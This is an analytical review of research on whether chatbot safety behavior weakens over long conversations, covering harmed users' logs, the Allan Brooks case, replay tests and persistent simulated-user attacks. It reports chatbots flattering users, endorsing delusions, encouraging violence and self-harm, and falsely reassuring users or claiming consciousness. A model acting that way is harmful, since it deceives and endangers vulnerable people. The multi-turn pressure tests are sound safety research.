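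The replies to violence look worse. Users expressed violent thoughts towards others in 82 confirmed messages, and chatbots encouraged or facilitated the violence in 33.3% of cases and discouraged it in 16.7%. The 33.3% comes from the later summary. The first version also gave 17% for encouragement, which looks like a mix-up with the discouragement figure. One user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend, and the chatbot suggested he try to resurrect her before taking revenge. The labels for these replies were no more reliable in the human check, where reviewers confirmed three of ten for encouragement and three of ten for discouragement.

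These figures show that chatbots often failed people in crisis, but not whether the failures became more common as conversations went on, because Moore and colleagues did not split the figures by position in the conversation. Even if they had, 69 messages would have been too few to settle the question. With about 35 early messages and 35 late ones, a difference of less than roughly 23 percentage points could easily be chance. Even that estimate is optimistic, because it treats the messages as independent and only three users wrote five or more of them.

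### Romantic messages and longer conversations

Moore and colleagues found that conversations tended to continue more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, as after other messages. They suggest that safeguards on such topics may degrade over many turns.

For each code, they fitted an equation to the messages:

log(*R*) = β₀ + β₁*C* + β₂*f* + error

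Here *R* is the number of messages left in the conversation, *C* is 1 if the message carries the code and 0 if it doesn't, and *f* is the fraction of the conversation already over. Raising *e* to the power β₁ gives the ratio of the remaining length after messages with the code to the remaining length after messages without it. For romantic interest, that ratio was above two.

The equation uses a message's content to predict how long the conversation lasts afterwards. To show that length makes replies less safe, the researchers would instead have needed to compare the chance of an unsafe reply at message 20 with the chance at message 2,000, after similar user messages.

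The result is also weaker evidence about what prolongs a conversation than "predicted" suggests. In a conversation of *L* messages, the number remaining, *R*, is *L*(1 − *f*), where *f* is the fraction already sent. At the halfway point, 50 messages remain in a 100-message conversation and 100 remain in a 200-message one. Once the equation accounts for *f*, a higher *R* mostly reflects a higher *L*, so the result means roughly that romantic messages appear in conversations more than twice as long as other messages do. Declarations of love may have kept people talking, but long conversations may also have given romance time to develop, or users who wanted romance may have written the most.

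There is some sign of this last possibility. In the average user's log, about 9% of the chatbot's messages expressed romantic interest, but in all the logs combined, about 22% did. This difference means that such messages made up a larger share of the chatbot's messages to heavy users.

After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience, than it was across the whole collection of chat logs. That collection includes people who never treated the chatbot as a lover, so some of the increase reflects who was talking rather than what they had just written.

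### Who keeps a delusion going?

A chatbot may only repeat a false belief that the user already held. People have also built delusions around radio and television, which did not necessarily cause them. Alternatively, the chatbot's agreement may strengthen the belief, and the stronger belief may then draw more agreement from the chatbot.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tried to tell these apart with logs from the same 19 people. Of the messages, 15.3% of the users' and 28.6% of the chatbots' endorsed a delusion. Their statistical model estimates the chance that the next message will endorse one, given the earlier messages. Each endorsement makes later ones more likely, and this effect fades at a steady rate. The model includes four such effects: the user's messages on the chatbot's, the chatbot's on the user's, and each one's on their own later messages.

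| Influence | Initial strength | Turns until half has faded | Average effect on the log-odds of a delusional message |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message greatly raised the odds that the chatbot would endorse a delusion, but the effect mostly faded within a turn or two. The chatbot's own earlier endorsements had a smaller initial effect that lasted longer, and the chatbot kept making them. On average, they roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion (an increase of 1.09 in log-odds). Mehta and colleagues conclude that users tend to start delusions, which chatbots then tend to sustain. They recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after an unsafe reply as well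 as whether it avoids writing one.

The estimates also imply, though the researchers do not say so, that the influence of a chatbot's earlier messages on its next reply levels off quickly. If the chatbot endorsed a delusion in every reply, that influence would approach a limit of about four times the influence of a single reply, and would come within 5% of the limit after 11 replies. A run of 300 such replies would therefore influence the next one scarcely more than a run of 15. On this account, the conversation falls into a self-sustaining pattern quite early and stays in it. However, the model has no term for the length of the conversation, so it could not have detected any slow decline in safety behavior over hundreds of turns.

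The evidence for mutual influence is statistical. When Mehta and colleagues removed the chatbot's influence on the user from their model, it fitted the logs significantly worse (χ² = 2,988 with 3 degrees of freedom). But with 390,447 messages, even a small effect would be statistically significant, and the chatbot's messages could help predict the user's without causing them. For example, if a user and a chatbot discuss faster-than-light travel for an hour, each one's messages will help predict the other's, regardless of who is leading the conversation. The researchers acknowledge that hidden causes such as a shared topic could mislead them. They ruled out an experiment because it would be unethical to draw people into delusions.

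The labels could add to the problem. The language model that labeled each message also received the three before it, so a delusional message may have made it more likely to label the next one delusional. That would inflate the study's estimates of short-range influence. Mehta and colleagues treat the labels as correct in their calculations, although about a third of the user messages labeled delusional were not delusional by the human raters' standard.

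### Allan Brooks's three weeks

Allan Brooks, the Toronto recruiter who escaped a delusion with Gemini's help, later helped Moore and colleagues find participants and is among the people suing OpenAI. His chat log is the best-documented case of a single delusional spiral.

For a couple of years he used ChatGPT for ordinary things, such as recipes and financial advice (Futurism). He once asked whether his dog would die after eating shepherd's pie (Michigan Public, 2026). In May 2025 he asked a question about pi. The conversation turned to the nature of mathematics and reality, and soon ChatGPT told him he was creating a new framework for understanding the world.

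Over the next 21 days he talked with the chatbot for 300 hours, more than 14 hours a day. He had no history of mental illness, but he came to believe that his mathematics could break encryption and power a levitation beam. According to an online summary of the New York Times report, his health, work and family life suffered, he thought he was under surveillance, and he contacted cybersecurity agencies.

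Brooks had doubts throughout and asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times. The New York Times reporters found that it reassured him each time that the discovery was real. In one instance, according to a case summary by the clinicians Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, he asked whether ChatGPT was just hyping him up.

The reality checks in this log don't show that safety behavior wore down over the conversation. If ChatGPT gave the wrong answer every time, its failure rate on those questions was 100% from the first to the last. In that case, either the decline came earlier, between the question about pi and the first request for a check, or there was no decline and the model would have failed such a question in a short conversation too. Sending the first check without the history, as suggested for Adam Raine's messages, would help to show which.

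Steven Adler, who led safety research projects at OpenAI until late 2024, also analyzed the log. Fortune (2025) reported on his work, writing that the conversation ran to more than a million words and that ChatGPT led Brooks to think the world's technological infrastructure was in imminent danger. Winsome Marketing's *ChatGPT's Million-Word Descent*, a less reliable account from a marketing blog, adds that ChatGPT repeatedly told Brooks it was flagging their conversation to OpenAI for review. ChatGPT's claim is not evidence that it did so. If the blog's account is right, Brooks had reason to expect people at OpenAI to step in, which may have made him less likely to look for help elsewhere.

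Brooks had used the chatbot for two years without incident, which suggests that long use alone did not cause the spiral. In May 2025 the subject of his conversations changed, and the product may have changed too. In April, OpenAI had admitted that an update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, and it had introduced memory across chats.

### The 185 reports

Other people's accounts point to the same months. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 185 reports that the Human Line Project collected through its website between August 2025 and February 2026. Affected people wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote 90. Pairs of clinicians coded the reports.

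Delusions appeared in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had reportedly validated the beliefs. The most common theme was a belief that the AI was conscious. The writers often described isolation, broken relationships and lost jobs, and four of the second-hand reports described a death by suicide. About two thirds of the cases involved ChatGPT.

Only 86 reports gave a date for the start of the harm, and most of them fell between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that this period coincides with the changes to GPT-4o and ChatGPT's memory, but add that the cluster may only reflect growing use. The survey's timing could also have produced it. The form opened in August 2025, when the subject was in the news, and people may be more likely to report a recent crisis than one from 2023. People whose harm began at the end of 2025 had only weeks to recognize and report it.

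Among the 64 reports that gave a length of chatbot use, the median was 12 months. Morrin and colleagues suggest that risk may emerge over sustained use and list safety degradation in long conversations as one possible mechanism. Their data can't test this, because 12 months of use could consist of hundreds of short chats and the writers were recalling events rather than supplying logs. The clinicians agreed only moderately on whether a report described a delusion (kappa .52), as might be expected when the evidence is a few paragraphs in a web form.

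### The missing comparison group

The three studies are not fully independent. Two of them use the same 19 people, and the third drew on the support group that many of those people came from. All the participants chose to come forward because they believed a chatbot had harmed them or someone close to them, so these studies, like the lawsuits, can't be used to estimate how often heavy use ends in harm.

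The logs also come mostly from one model, GPT-4o, which wrote 81% of the messages for which the model is known. GPT-5 wrote 11.8%. Moore and colleagues still found sycophancy and delusions in the GPT-5 conversations but had too few of those conversations to compare the two models. When a user had asked ChatGPT to regenerate a reply, the researchers kept only one branch of the conversation, so a cautious answer that the user rejected may be missing from the analysis even if the export was complete.

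The most serious gap is the lack of logs from people who used the same chatbots just as heavily and came to no harm. If 70% of GPT-4o's messages to them were also sycophantic, the behavior could still be dangerous for some people, but it would not explain why these 19 users were harmed and others weren't. If the figure were 30%, the case against the chatbot would be much stronger. Such logs would also show whether replies in 1,000-message conversations are usually this bad or whether these particular conversations had gone wrong long before that point.

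Researchers who rely on volunteers will struggle to assemble that group, but developers already have the conversations. Moore and colleagues ask companies to share anonymized data on harmful episodes with outside researchers, including borderline ones that led to no reported harm. Adler has warned against leaving the analysis to the companies. In a passage quoted by Santa Clara University, he wrote that they tend to publish material suggesting they are "on top of mental health impacts." Moore and other colleagues have meanwhile turned the 19 users' logs into DelusionEval, a test of newer models.

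## Does safety behavior decline when only the length changes?

A longer history can make a chatbot's next reply less safe, but the main experiments on this question do not vary length alone. A longer conversation usually also contains more of the user's beliefs, more of the chatbot's earlier replies and a deeper crisis. The closest approach is a replay test, in which researchers give a model a recorded conversation history and score its next reply. They can put the same user message after a short history and after a long one.

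### Real histories with more context added

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed conversations from 18 of the 19 harmed users to newer models. They cut the logs into windows of up to 20 messages and kept 589 in which they had confirmed a behavior of interest, such as a chatbot endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm. At each user message in a window, the tested model received the real conversation up to that point and wrote a reply, which GPT-5.1 then labeled. The tested model always saw the original chatbot's earlier replies, never its own, so one bad reply could not affect the next.

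The main test gave the model no messages from before the window. In a separate test, Moore and colleagues added up to 400 of the messages immediately before it. With 350 added, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after the user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. These figures are for GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026 and the only one for which they report results with different numbers of earlier messages. It was also one of the best models in the main test, discouraging self-harm in 70.0% of replies, compared with 47.4% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 37.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Weaker models might decline more or less than GPT-5.4.

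A failure here means that the reply didn't discourage self-harm, not that it encouraged it. The judge scored every reply in 40 windows from six people, and some of the users' messages probably didn't call for a warning. The original chatbots discouraged self-harm in only 28.0% of their replies in these windows, even though the researchers chose the windows because the chatbot did so at some point. The 41.1% is therefore not a rate of dangerous replies. The increase is still worrying, because GPT-5.4 often warned the user in these windows when it read less history.

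Errors by the judge, GPT-5.1, may account for some of the change. It agreed with the majority of human raters on 79.8% of chatbot messages (kappa .509). Random errors at that rate would not create a trend with length, only make one harder to detect. But the judge also reads the messages before each reply, and it may make different mistakes when there are several hundred more of them.

The comparison also doesn't show how a late reply differs from a first one, because it starts partway through a conversation. Even with nothing added, the model's input includes up to 19 earlier messages from the window itself, so the result describes the difference between conversations of up to about ten turns and conversations of nearly 200.

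### Only long conversations have 350 earlier messages

Moore and colleagues counted a reply at a given depth only if the conversation had that many earlier messages. A window that starts at message 40, for example, has only 39 messages before it and can't be counted as having 350. But this rule also changes which conversations are compared. With no earlier messages added, windows from short and long conversations all count. With 350 added, only windows from deep inside very long conversations remain, and half of the conversations in the source logs had no more than 14 messages.

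This alone could produce an increase in the failure rate. Suppose that GPT-5.4 fails on 26% of replies in three quarters of the windows and on 42% in the remaining quarter, where the users are in a more serious or confusing crisis, and that adding earlier messages doesn't change these rates. With nothing added, its overall failure rate would be 30%. If only the harder quarter comes from conversations long enough to supply 350 earlier messages, its failure rate at that depth would be 42%. The rate would rise by almost exactly as much as Moore and colleagues found, even though length had no effect.

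The remedy is to use the same windows at every depth. Moore and colleagues report such a uniform-sample check for the delusional behaviors as a group and for discouraging violence, but not for discouraging self-harm. We therefore can't tell how much of the 11-point increase in the self-harm figure comes from the longer history and how much from the change in conversations. They present the check in two charts, but don't discuss in the text whether the trends held up or how large they were. A uniform sample also leaves out users who wrote shorter conversations, since all its windows come from deep inside long ones.

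### Holding earlier replies constant

Longer histories from these logs also contain more bad replies by the original chatbot, which the tested model reads as its own. To separate the number of messages from this influence, Moore and colleagues fitted an equation to the scores:

*y* = α + β₁(*N*/100) + β₂(*p*/0.1) + error

*y* is 1 if the reply shows a behavior and 0 if it doesn't, *N* is the number of added messages, and *p* is the share of earlier chatbot messages in the context that show the same behavior. β₁ is the change in the chance of the behavior for every 100 added messages when *p* stays the same.

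For each 100 messages, GPT-5.4 became about 6 percentage points more likely to show relationship behaviors, such as expressing romantic interest, about 4 points more likely to show delusional behaviors, and about 4 points less likely to discourage harm. Moore and colleagues found no clear effect on sycophancy or on facilitating harm.

Facilitating harm is the most dangerous kind of reply, and the equation shows no clear increase in it with a longer history. In the main test, GPT-5.4 never facilitated self-harm and facilitated violence in 0.7% of replies. However, it discouraged harm less often when the history was longer. A chatbot that stops warning someone is still unsafe, but that failure is different from the worst ones the Raines allege.

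The increase in delusional behavior may also be less serious than the category's name suggests. The category combines four behaviors that GPT-5.4 showed at very different rates in the main test. It endorsed a delusion in 1.2% of replies but used metaphysical themes in 41.1%. A 4-point increase in the category could come mostly from replies with metaphysical themes, with few more that endorse a delusion.

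The equation has no term for the window or user a reply came from, or for what the user wrote, so it can't separate the effect of length from the effect of changes in the conversation. If users grew more disturbed over hundreds of messages, the added history would contain more disturbed text, and any effect of that text would appear in the equation as an effect of length.

The mix of behaviors tested also changes with depth. At 350 added messages, no conversation was long enough to test whether the chatbot claimed a unique connection with the user. In the main test, GPT-5.4 did this in only 0.9% of replies, compared with 21.1% for expressing romantic interest and 10.2% for expressing friendship. Leaving out claims of a unique connection raises the average for the relationship category from 11.1% to about 15.7%, even if the model's behavior doesn't change. This shift is too small to explain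 6 points per 100 messages over the whole range, but it could inflate the estimate.

The depth test therefore provides moderate evidence that GPT-5.4 becomes less protective when it reads more of a troubled conversation. It provides weaker evidence about the effect of length alone, because the researchers never added 350 messages of ordinary conversation.

### Why GPT-4o looked safer on a second run

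When Moore and colleagues reran GPT-4o on the same histories, it behaved much better than the chatbots in the original logs, even though GPT-4o had written most of the original replies for which the model is known. Delusional behaviors appeared in 86.2% of the scored original replies and 50.3% of the rerun replies. Sycophancy fell from 62.2% to 35.5%, relationship behaviors from 67.0% to 36.0%, and facilitating harm from 11.7% to 6.7%.

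Moore and colleagues expected a gap because they had deliberately chosen harmful conversations, starting with the tenth of windows in which a behavior was most common. A chatbot's replies vary from one attempt to the next, so windows chosen this way include some in which the original chatbot happened to do unusually badly. If someone tosses a coin ten times in each of 1,000 rounds, keeps the 100 rounds with the most heads and repeats them with the same coin, the share of heads will drop back to about half.

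Selection doesn't explain everything. Some windows were selected because the original chatbot had discouraged harm, so by the same logic a second run should discourage it less often. The share of replies that discouraged violence did fall, from 19.1% to 7.2%, but the share that discouraged self-harm rose slightly, from 28.0% to 30.0%.

The original chatbots may also have had a system prompt, memories from other chats and the whole earlier conversation, while the rerun model had at most the window. For the rerun, the researchers used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which predates OpenAI's changes to the model in spring 2025. About a quarter of the original replies came from models not identified in the logs, and some came from GPT-5.

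The missing history could be one cause of the gap. If GPT-4o behaves worse with 1,000 earlier messages than with 15, a test that includes only 15 will make it look safer than it was for the people who used it. Moore and colleagues warn that their test may underestimate how common these behaviors are in some real products. They didn't run GPT-4o with the added history, so the size of this effect is unknown.

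### The same prompts after different histories

Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, tested the same prompts after different amounts of a single conversation, to avoid comparing different conversations. A researcher produced it in September 2025 by chatting with GPT-5 Instant in ChatGPT while playing Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. By the end, the chatbot had adopted the name Anima and claimed to be conscious, and it was helping Lee keep a log of evidence for the simulation. Lee saw himself as an administrator who could edit reality.

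In December, the researchers gave this history to five models, with Anima's messages presented as the model's own. Each model answered 12 prompts with no history, after the first 50 turns, and after all 116 turns, which is roughly 22,000 words. (Nicholls and colleagues count user and assistant turns separately, so the 116 turns are probably 116 messages.) In the prompts, among other things, Lee planned to stop his psychiatric medication, wanted to hide his beliefs from his psychiatrist, and declared his love for the chatbot.

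Human raters scored each reply from 0 to 3 on four risky behaviors, such as accepting a delusion as true, and on four protective ones, such as showing concern for Lee's wellbeing. The Risk score is the average for the risky behaviors, and the Safety score is the average for the protective ones.

GPT-4o's safety declined sharply as the conversation history grew. Its Risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after the full 116, while its Safety score fell from 0.71 to 0.31 and then 0.15. When asked whether it was conscious, it said with no history that it did not "experience emotions or consciousness," but with the full history it called itself "an emergent mind." Nicholls and colleagues also ranked the three conditions for each prompt from least to most risky. GPT-4o's average rank was 1.71 places higher with the full history than with none, out of a possible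 2, which means that nearly every prompt drew a riskier reply with the full history.

Gemini 3 Pro's Risk score also rose, from 0.90 to 2.08. Without history it often challenged Lee's beliefs, but by 50 turns it had almost stopped, and its score for challenging them fell from 1.75 to 0.25.

Grok 4.1 Fast was already risky before it had any conversation history, scoring 1.65 on Risk. When Lee wrote in a first message that he wanted distance from his family so he could focus on his mission, Grok advised him to block their texts and change his phone number. Its average Risk score across the three conditions was 1.91, but the increase with history narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = .052). Grok's main problem was its high initial risk rather than decline, and a single-prompt test would have found it.

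The other two models became safer. GPT-5.2 Instant's Safety score rose from 1.71 with no history to 2.71 after 50 turns, and its Risk score fell from 0.33 to 0.04. Claude Opus 4.5's Safety score rose from 1.96 to 2.79, then fell to 2.47 with the full history. Its Risk score was low throughout.

The replies suggest why a longer history helped them. In the prompt about being an administrator of reality, GPT-5.2 at first treated Lee's language as a metaphor, a possible reading of a single message, and offered to help him write a creative manifesto. After 50 turns, the history gave it good reason to think Lee was ill, and it refused to design experiments to test the simulation.

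These results show that not every chatbot becomes less safe as a delusional conversation grows, but that the effect can be strong. GPT-4o and Gemini answered the same prompts in all three conditions, so a change in the final user message can't explain their decline.

But Nicholls and colleagues write that they can't attribute the effect to length alone. The later turns contained more extreme material, including Lee's grandiosity and the chatbot's claims to be conscious. They think an equally long but unremarkable conversation would be unlikely to cause the same harm, though they didn't test one.

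The evidence also comes from one invented user with one delusion. The statistical tests used 12 prompts, and each model wrote only one reply to each prompt in each condition. When the researchers generated five more replies in each of two cases, the model mostly took the same position again. The raters didn't know which model had written a reply, but they knew how much history the model had read, which could have influenced their scores. The GPT-4o tested was the original May 2024 release, not the more sycophantic 2025 version.

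Some of the most alarming replies don't show whether length had an effect. In one prompt, Lee described suicide indirectly, as a kind of graduation, and both GPT-4o and Grok responded with encouragement. The researchers sent that prompt only after the full history, because it referred to the story as a whole, so there are no replies after a shorter history to compare.

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticizes the study for testing only five models, using an adaptive script and leaving out delusions about AI itself. The adaptive script matters less than it may seem, because the researcher improvised Lee's messages in response to ChatGPT but then gave every tested model the same transcript. The criticism about AI delusions is hard to accept, since Lee falls in love with the chatbot and believes that it has become conscious. The small number of models is a real limit, especially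 because they split into groups that moved in opposite directions.

### Two OpenAI models with opposite results

GPT-5.2 became more protective with a longer history, while GPT-5.4, a later model from the same company, became less protective. The two studies may have measured different parts of the same curve. GPT-5.2 improved between no history and 50 turns, after which its scores leveled off. In DelusionEval, GPT-5.4's input usually included some of the conversation even with nothing added, and often already contained signs of a crisis. A model's responses could improve with the first evidence that a user is ill and then become less reliable over the next few hundred messages. Claude's Safety score rose and then fell in this way, although the drop between 50 and 116 turns was well within what chance could produce.

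The histories differed too. Lee's was written to escalate, and by turn 50 the signs of illness were plain. In real logs, users switch between topics, and hundreds of unrelated messages may surround an important disclosure. A third possibility is that GPT-5.4 declined less than it appears to have, and that the longest conversations were harder. Running both models on both sets of histories would help show which explanation is right. On present evidence, whether a long and troubled history makes a chatbot less safe depends heavily on the model.

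### When pressure rises with length

In a replay test, the tested model's mistakes don't affect the rest of the conversation. Other researchers let the chatbot hold a live conversation with a simulated user, a language model instructed to play a person in distress or someone with a harmful aim. Each of the chatbot's replies then enters the context and affects what follows, as in real use. But the simulated user also reacts, insists and escalates, so the pressure on the chatbot increases along with the length of the conversation.

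Nicholls and colleagues note that such studies usually run for 8 to 20 turns and that several found risk building up gradually. One of them is SIM-VAIL, a test that Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe in *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*. Its 810 conversations lasted at most ten turns, too short to reveal much about a conversation like Allan Brooks's.

SIM-VAIL also ended a conversation early once the auditor running the test had found a failure. This makes early and late turns difficult to compare, because only conversations with no earlier failure found reach turn 10. Suppose that 50 conversations involve a fragile chatbot that has a 20% chance of failing at each turn, and another 50 involve a robust one that has a 2% chance. At turn 1, the failure rate is 11%. By turn 10, most of the fragile chatbot's conversations have ended, and the failure rate among the remaining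 conversations is about 4.5%, although neither chatbot has changed. Stopping early can therefore hide a decline, and it also makes it impossible to see whether a chatbot would have recovered.

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) let their conversations continue after a failure and run for much longer. They tested three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B. Each conversation began with one of two harmful requests, either for medical guidance that should come from a professional or for dangerous information about weapons. A second copy of the same model then played a user who kept pursuing the request. A classifier, Llama Guard 4, labeled every reply as safe or unsafe.

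Salmani and Lewis count depth in single messages, starting from zero with the original request. Their greatest depth, 101, is the model's 51st reply. For short conversations, they explored every path in a branching tree. The model wrote two alternative replies to each message, and the simulated user wrote two follow-ups to each reply, which gave 2,048 paths by the sixth reply. They built ten trees for each model and request. For long conversations, a full tree would be too large, so they sampled 2,500 conversations per model and request.

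| Model | Request | Safe at 1st reply | Safe at 6th reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The failure rate per reply goes up, so safety behavior is declining and failures are not only accumulating. The decline is large and appears in all six combinations. But the results don't show that the number of turns caused it, and Salmani and Lewis don't claim that they do. By the 51st reply, the user has asked again many times and the chatbot has often already given in.

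Salmani and Lewis looked at whether the simulated user was simply becoming more aggressive. According to the classifier, the user's messages generally became safer over the conversation, while the chatbot's replies became less safe. That makes it harder to blame the latest user message for the decline. But they acknowledge that a polite follow-up, such as a request for more detail, can pursue a harmful aim without containing anything a classifier would flag.

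The classifier may also mislabel a harmless late reply as unsafe if it takes into account a long earlier exchange about weapons. Salmani and Lewis raise this possibility and leave a comparison with other classifiers or human raters to later work. The study also provides little evidence about distressed users of commercial products. Its simulated users were trying to obtain something forbidden, its models are fairly small, and two requests are too few to represent harmful requests in general.

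### A steep fall, then a slow one

More than two thirds of the decline in these conversations happened by the sixth reply. Averaged over the six combinations, the share of safe replies fell from 96% at the first reply to 49% at the sixth, or about 9 percentage points per reply. Over the next 45 replies it fell to about 31%, or 0.4 points per reply.

This pattern can arise even if a chatbot doesn't become steadily weaker. Suppose that, throughout a conversation, each safe reply has a 15% chance of being followed by an unsafe one, and each unsafe reply has a 6.5% chance of being followed by a safe one. If 96% of first replies are safe, about 50% of sixth replies will be. The share will then settle at around 30%, where as many conversations switch from unsafe to safe at each step as switch from safe to unsafe. In this example, the chance that a reply is safe depends on whether the previous one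 was, and the length of the conversation has no further effect.

That simple process would be almost flat after about 20 replies, but Salmani and Lewis describe a decline that continues, more slowly, through the later part of the conversation. Length may therefore have an additional effect, though a much smaller one than the fall from 96% to 31% suggests. Mehta and colleagues similarly estimated from the harmed users' logs that the influence of a chatbot's earlier replies stopped growing after about a dozen replies.

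GPT-4o's scores in the replay test also rose more slowly later on. Its Risk score rose by 0.73 over the first 50 turns of Lee's conversation and by 0.62 over the next 66, even though the later material was more extreme. But the scale ends at 3, which leaves less room for scores to rise near the top, and three measurements are too few to establish a curve.

If decline usually slows in this way, going from 5 turns to 50 may matter more than going from 500 to 5,000. The longest conversation in the harmed users' logs had 5,067 messages, and none of these experiments ran that long.

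| Study | Design | Length | Result | What else varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues, added history | Real histories replayed to GPT-5.4 | 0 or 350 added messages | Failure to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% | Content of the added messages; which conversations were long enough |
| Moore and colleagues, equation | Same test, with the share of similar earlier chatbot replies held constant | Per 100 added messages | Relationship behaviors up 6 points, delusional ones up 4, discouraging harm down 4; no clear change in sycophancy or facilitating harm | Users' messages; mix of conversations and behaviors |
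| Nicholls and colleagues | Same 12 prompts after parts of one role-played history | 0, 50 or 116 turns, probably single messages | Risk rose in GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro; Safety rose in GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.5 | Severity of the delusion; the chatbot's claims about itself |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Live conversations with a simulated user | Up to 10 turns | Risk built up over the conversation | Pressure from the user; conversations ended early after a failure |
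| Salmani and Lewis | Live conversations with a persistent simulated user | 1st, 6th and 51st reply | Safe replies fell from 85–100% to 38–61%, then 15–44% | Repeated requests; the chatbot's own unsafe replies |

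## Why would a long conversation weaken trained safety behavior?

In replay tests, the same troubled history made GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro less safe but made GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.5 safer. Any explanation of decline therefore has to allow for models that don't decline. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, and more than one may operate in the same conversation. The best evidence comes from experiments in which directly changing the suspected cause, and nothing else in the conversation, changes the replies.

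### Training on short dialogues

Safety training rewards a model for good replies in example conversations. This training carries over most reliably to new conversations that resemble the examples. If nearly all the examples are a few turns long, a 300-turn conversation is very different from them, and the model's behavior there may depend more on other learned tendencies, such as continuing text in the style of what came before.

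This mismatch would explain why OpenAI saw its safety training "degrade" in long exchanges. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, say the same mismatch causes chatbots to stop following their instructions, but they make this claim in their conclusion without testing it.

Models learn to refuse harmful requests by generalizing from training examples, and nobody outside the companies knows how well they generalize from short conversations to long ones. Rivasseau (2025), in *Invasive Context Engineering to Control Large Language Models*, argues that the number of examples needed to cover every kind of abuse grows exponentially with the length of the context. This argument rests on the number of possible texts, so it would apply to short messages too. There are already far more possible 20-word messages than any training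 set could hold, yet models refuse harmful requests in wordings that were not in their training data.

A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same safety lessons, one in short dialogues and one in long ones, and compare their replies at turn 200. If both declined equally, that would count against short training dialogues as the cause. The nearest result concerns role-play. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Abdulhai and colleagues in which reinforcement learning over many turns made models over 55% less inconsistent in their assigned roles. Longer training dialogues can evidently help, but this doesn't show that a lack of them caused the decline. Staying in character is also a different skill from responding safely to someone in crisis.

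### The shrinking system prompt

A system prompt of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) makes up 50% of a 2,000-token context but only 1% of a 100,000-token context. A smaller share doesn't necessarily mean less influence, though Rivasseau concludes that it must. The user's latest message may be only 20 tokens long, or 0.02% of the longer context, and it still largely determines what the reply is about.

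Models weigh earlier text through a process called attention. For each token the model writes, each attention head gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose the system prompt makes up 50% of a short context and 1% of a long one. A head that weighted all tokens equally would give the prompt 50% of its attention in the short context and 1% in the long one. If the head gave each prompt token 100 times the weight of any other token, the prompt would get 99% and 50%. Training determines these weights, so the prompt's share of the text isn't enough to predict them. The prompt's share of attention also doesn't determine its influence on the output, because different heads pick up different information and later stages of the model may not use it.

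In 2024, Li and colleagues measured how quickly chatbots stop following a system prompt, a problem they call instruction drift. They had two copies of Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own instructions, such as always replying in French. At each round, the researchers replaced the latest user message with a test question, and a short program scored whether the reply still followed the instructions. Averaged over 200 conversations, the score fell steadily, and the chatbot also began to follow the other copy's instructions.

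They also tracked one attention head in a smaller Llama 2 model. Its attention to the system prompt stayed nearly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply at the next turn. If the head had spread its attention evenly, attention to the prompt would instead have fallen a little with every token, including the model's own, as the prompt became a smaller share of the text.

Li and colleagues then increased that attention directly. If π is the share of attention on the system prompt, their method replaces it with π^*k*, where *k* is between 0 and 1. With *k* = 0.5, for example, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The chatbot followed its instructions better, but its score on a general knowledge test fell somewhat. This is causal evidence that attention to the prompt affects how well the chatbot follows it. It doesn't prove that falling attention caused the drift, since extra attention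 could help even if the drift had another cause.

Newer models also drift from an assigned role. Leins and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open-weight models play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 messages, 14 of them from the student, and model judges rated how strongly the student's symptoms showed on a scale from 0 to 54. With no intervention, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6. Re-inserting the full description of the student slowed the later part of the decline by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder slowed it by 22–27%. A new instruction aimed at the behaviors that had faded worked best, slowing the decline by 87%.

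The experiment doesn't fully test whether the system prompt's distance is the whole problem. If it were, we might expect a fresh copy just before the reply to solve it. But each copy applied to only one reply and the judges rated the student's replies in pairs, so at least half of the replies they rated had no fresh copy before them. Putting a copy before every reply would test this better.

Drift may also level off. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, compared three open-weight models with GPT-4.1 at each turn, measuring how far their probabilities for the next token differed. The gap settled around a stable level instead of growing, and reminders of the user's goal lowered that level. To estimate it, they fitted the equation

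Δ*D* = *a* + *bD* + error

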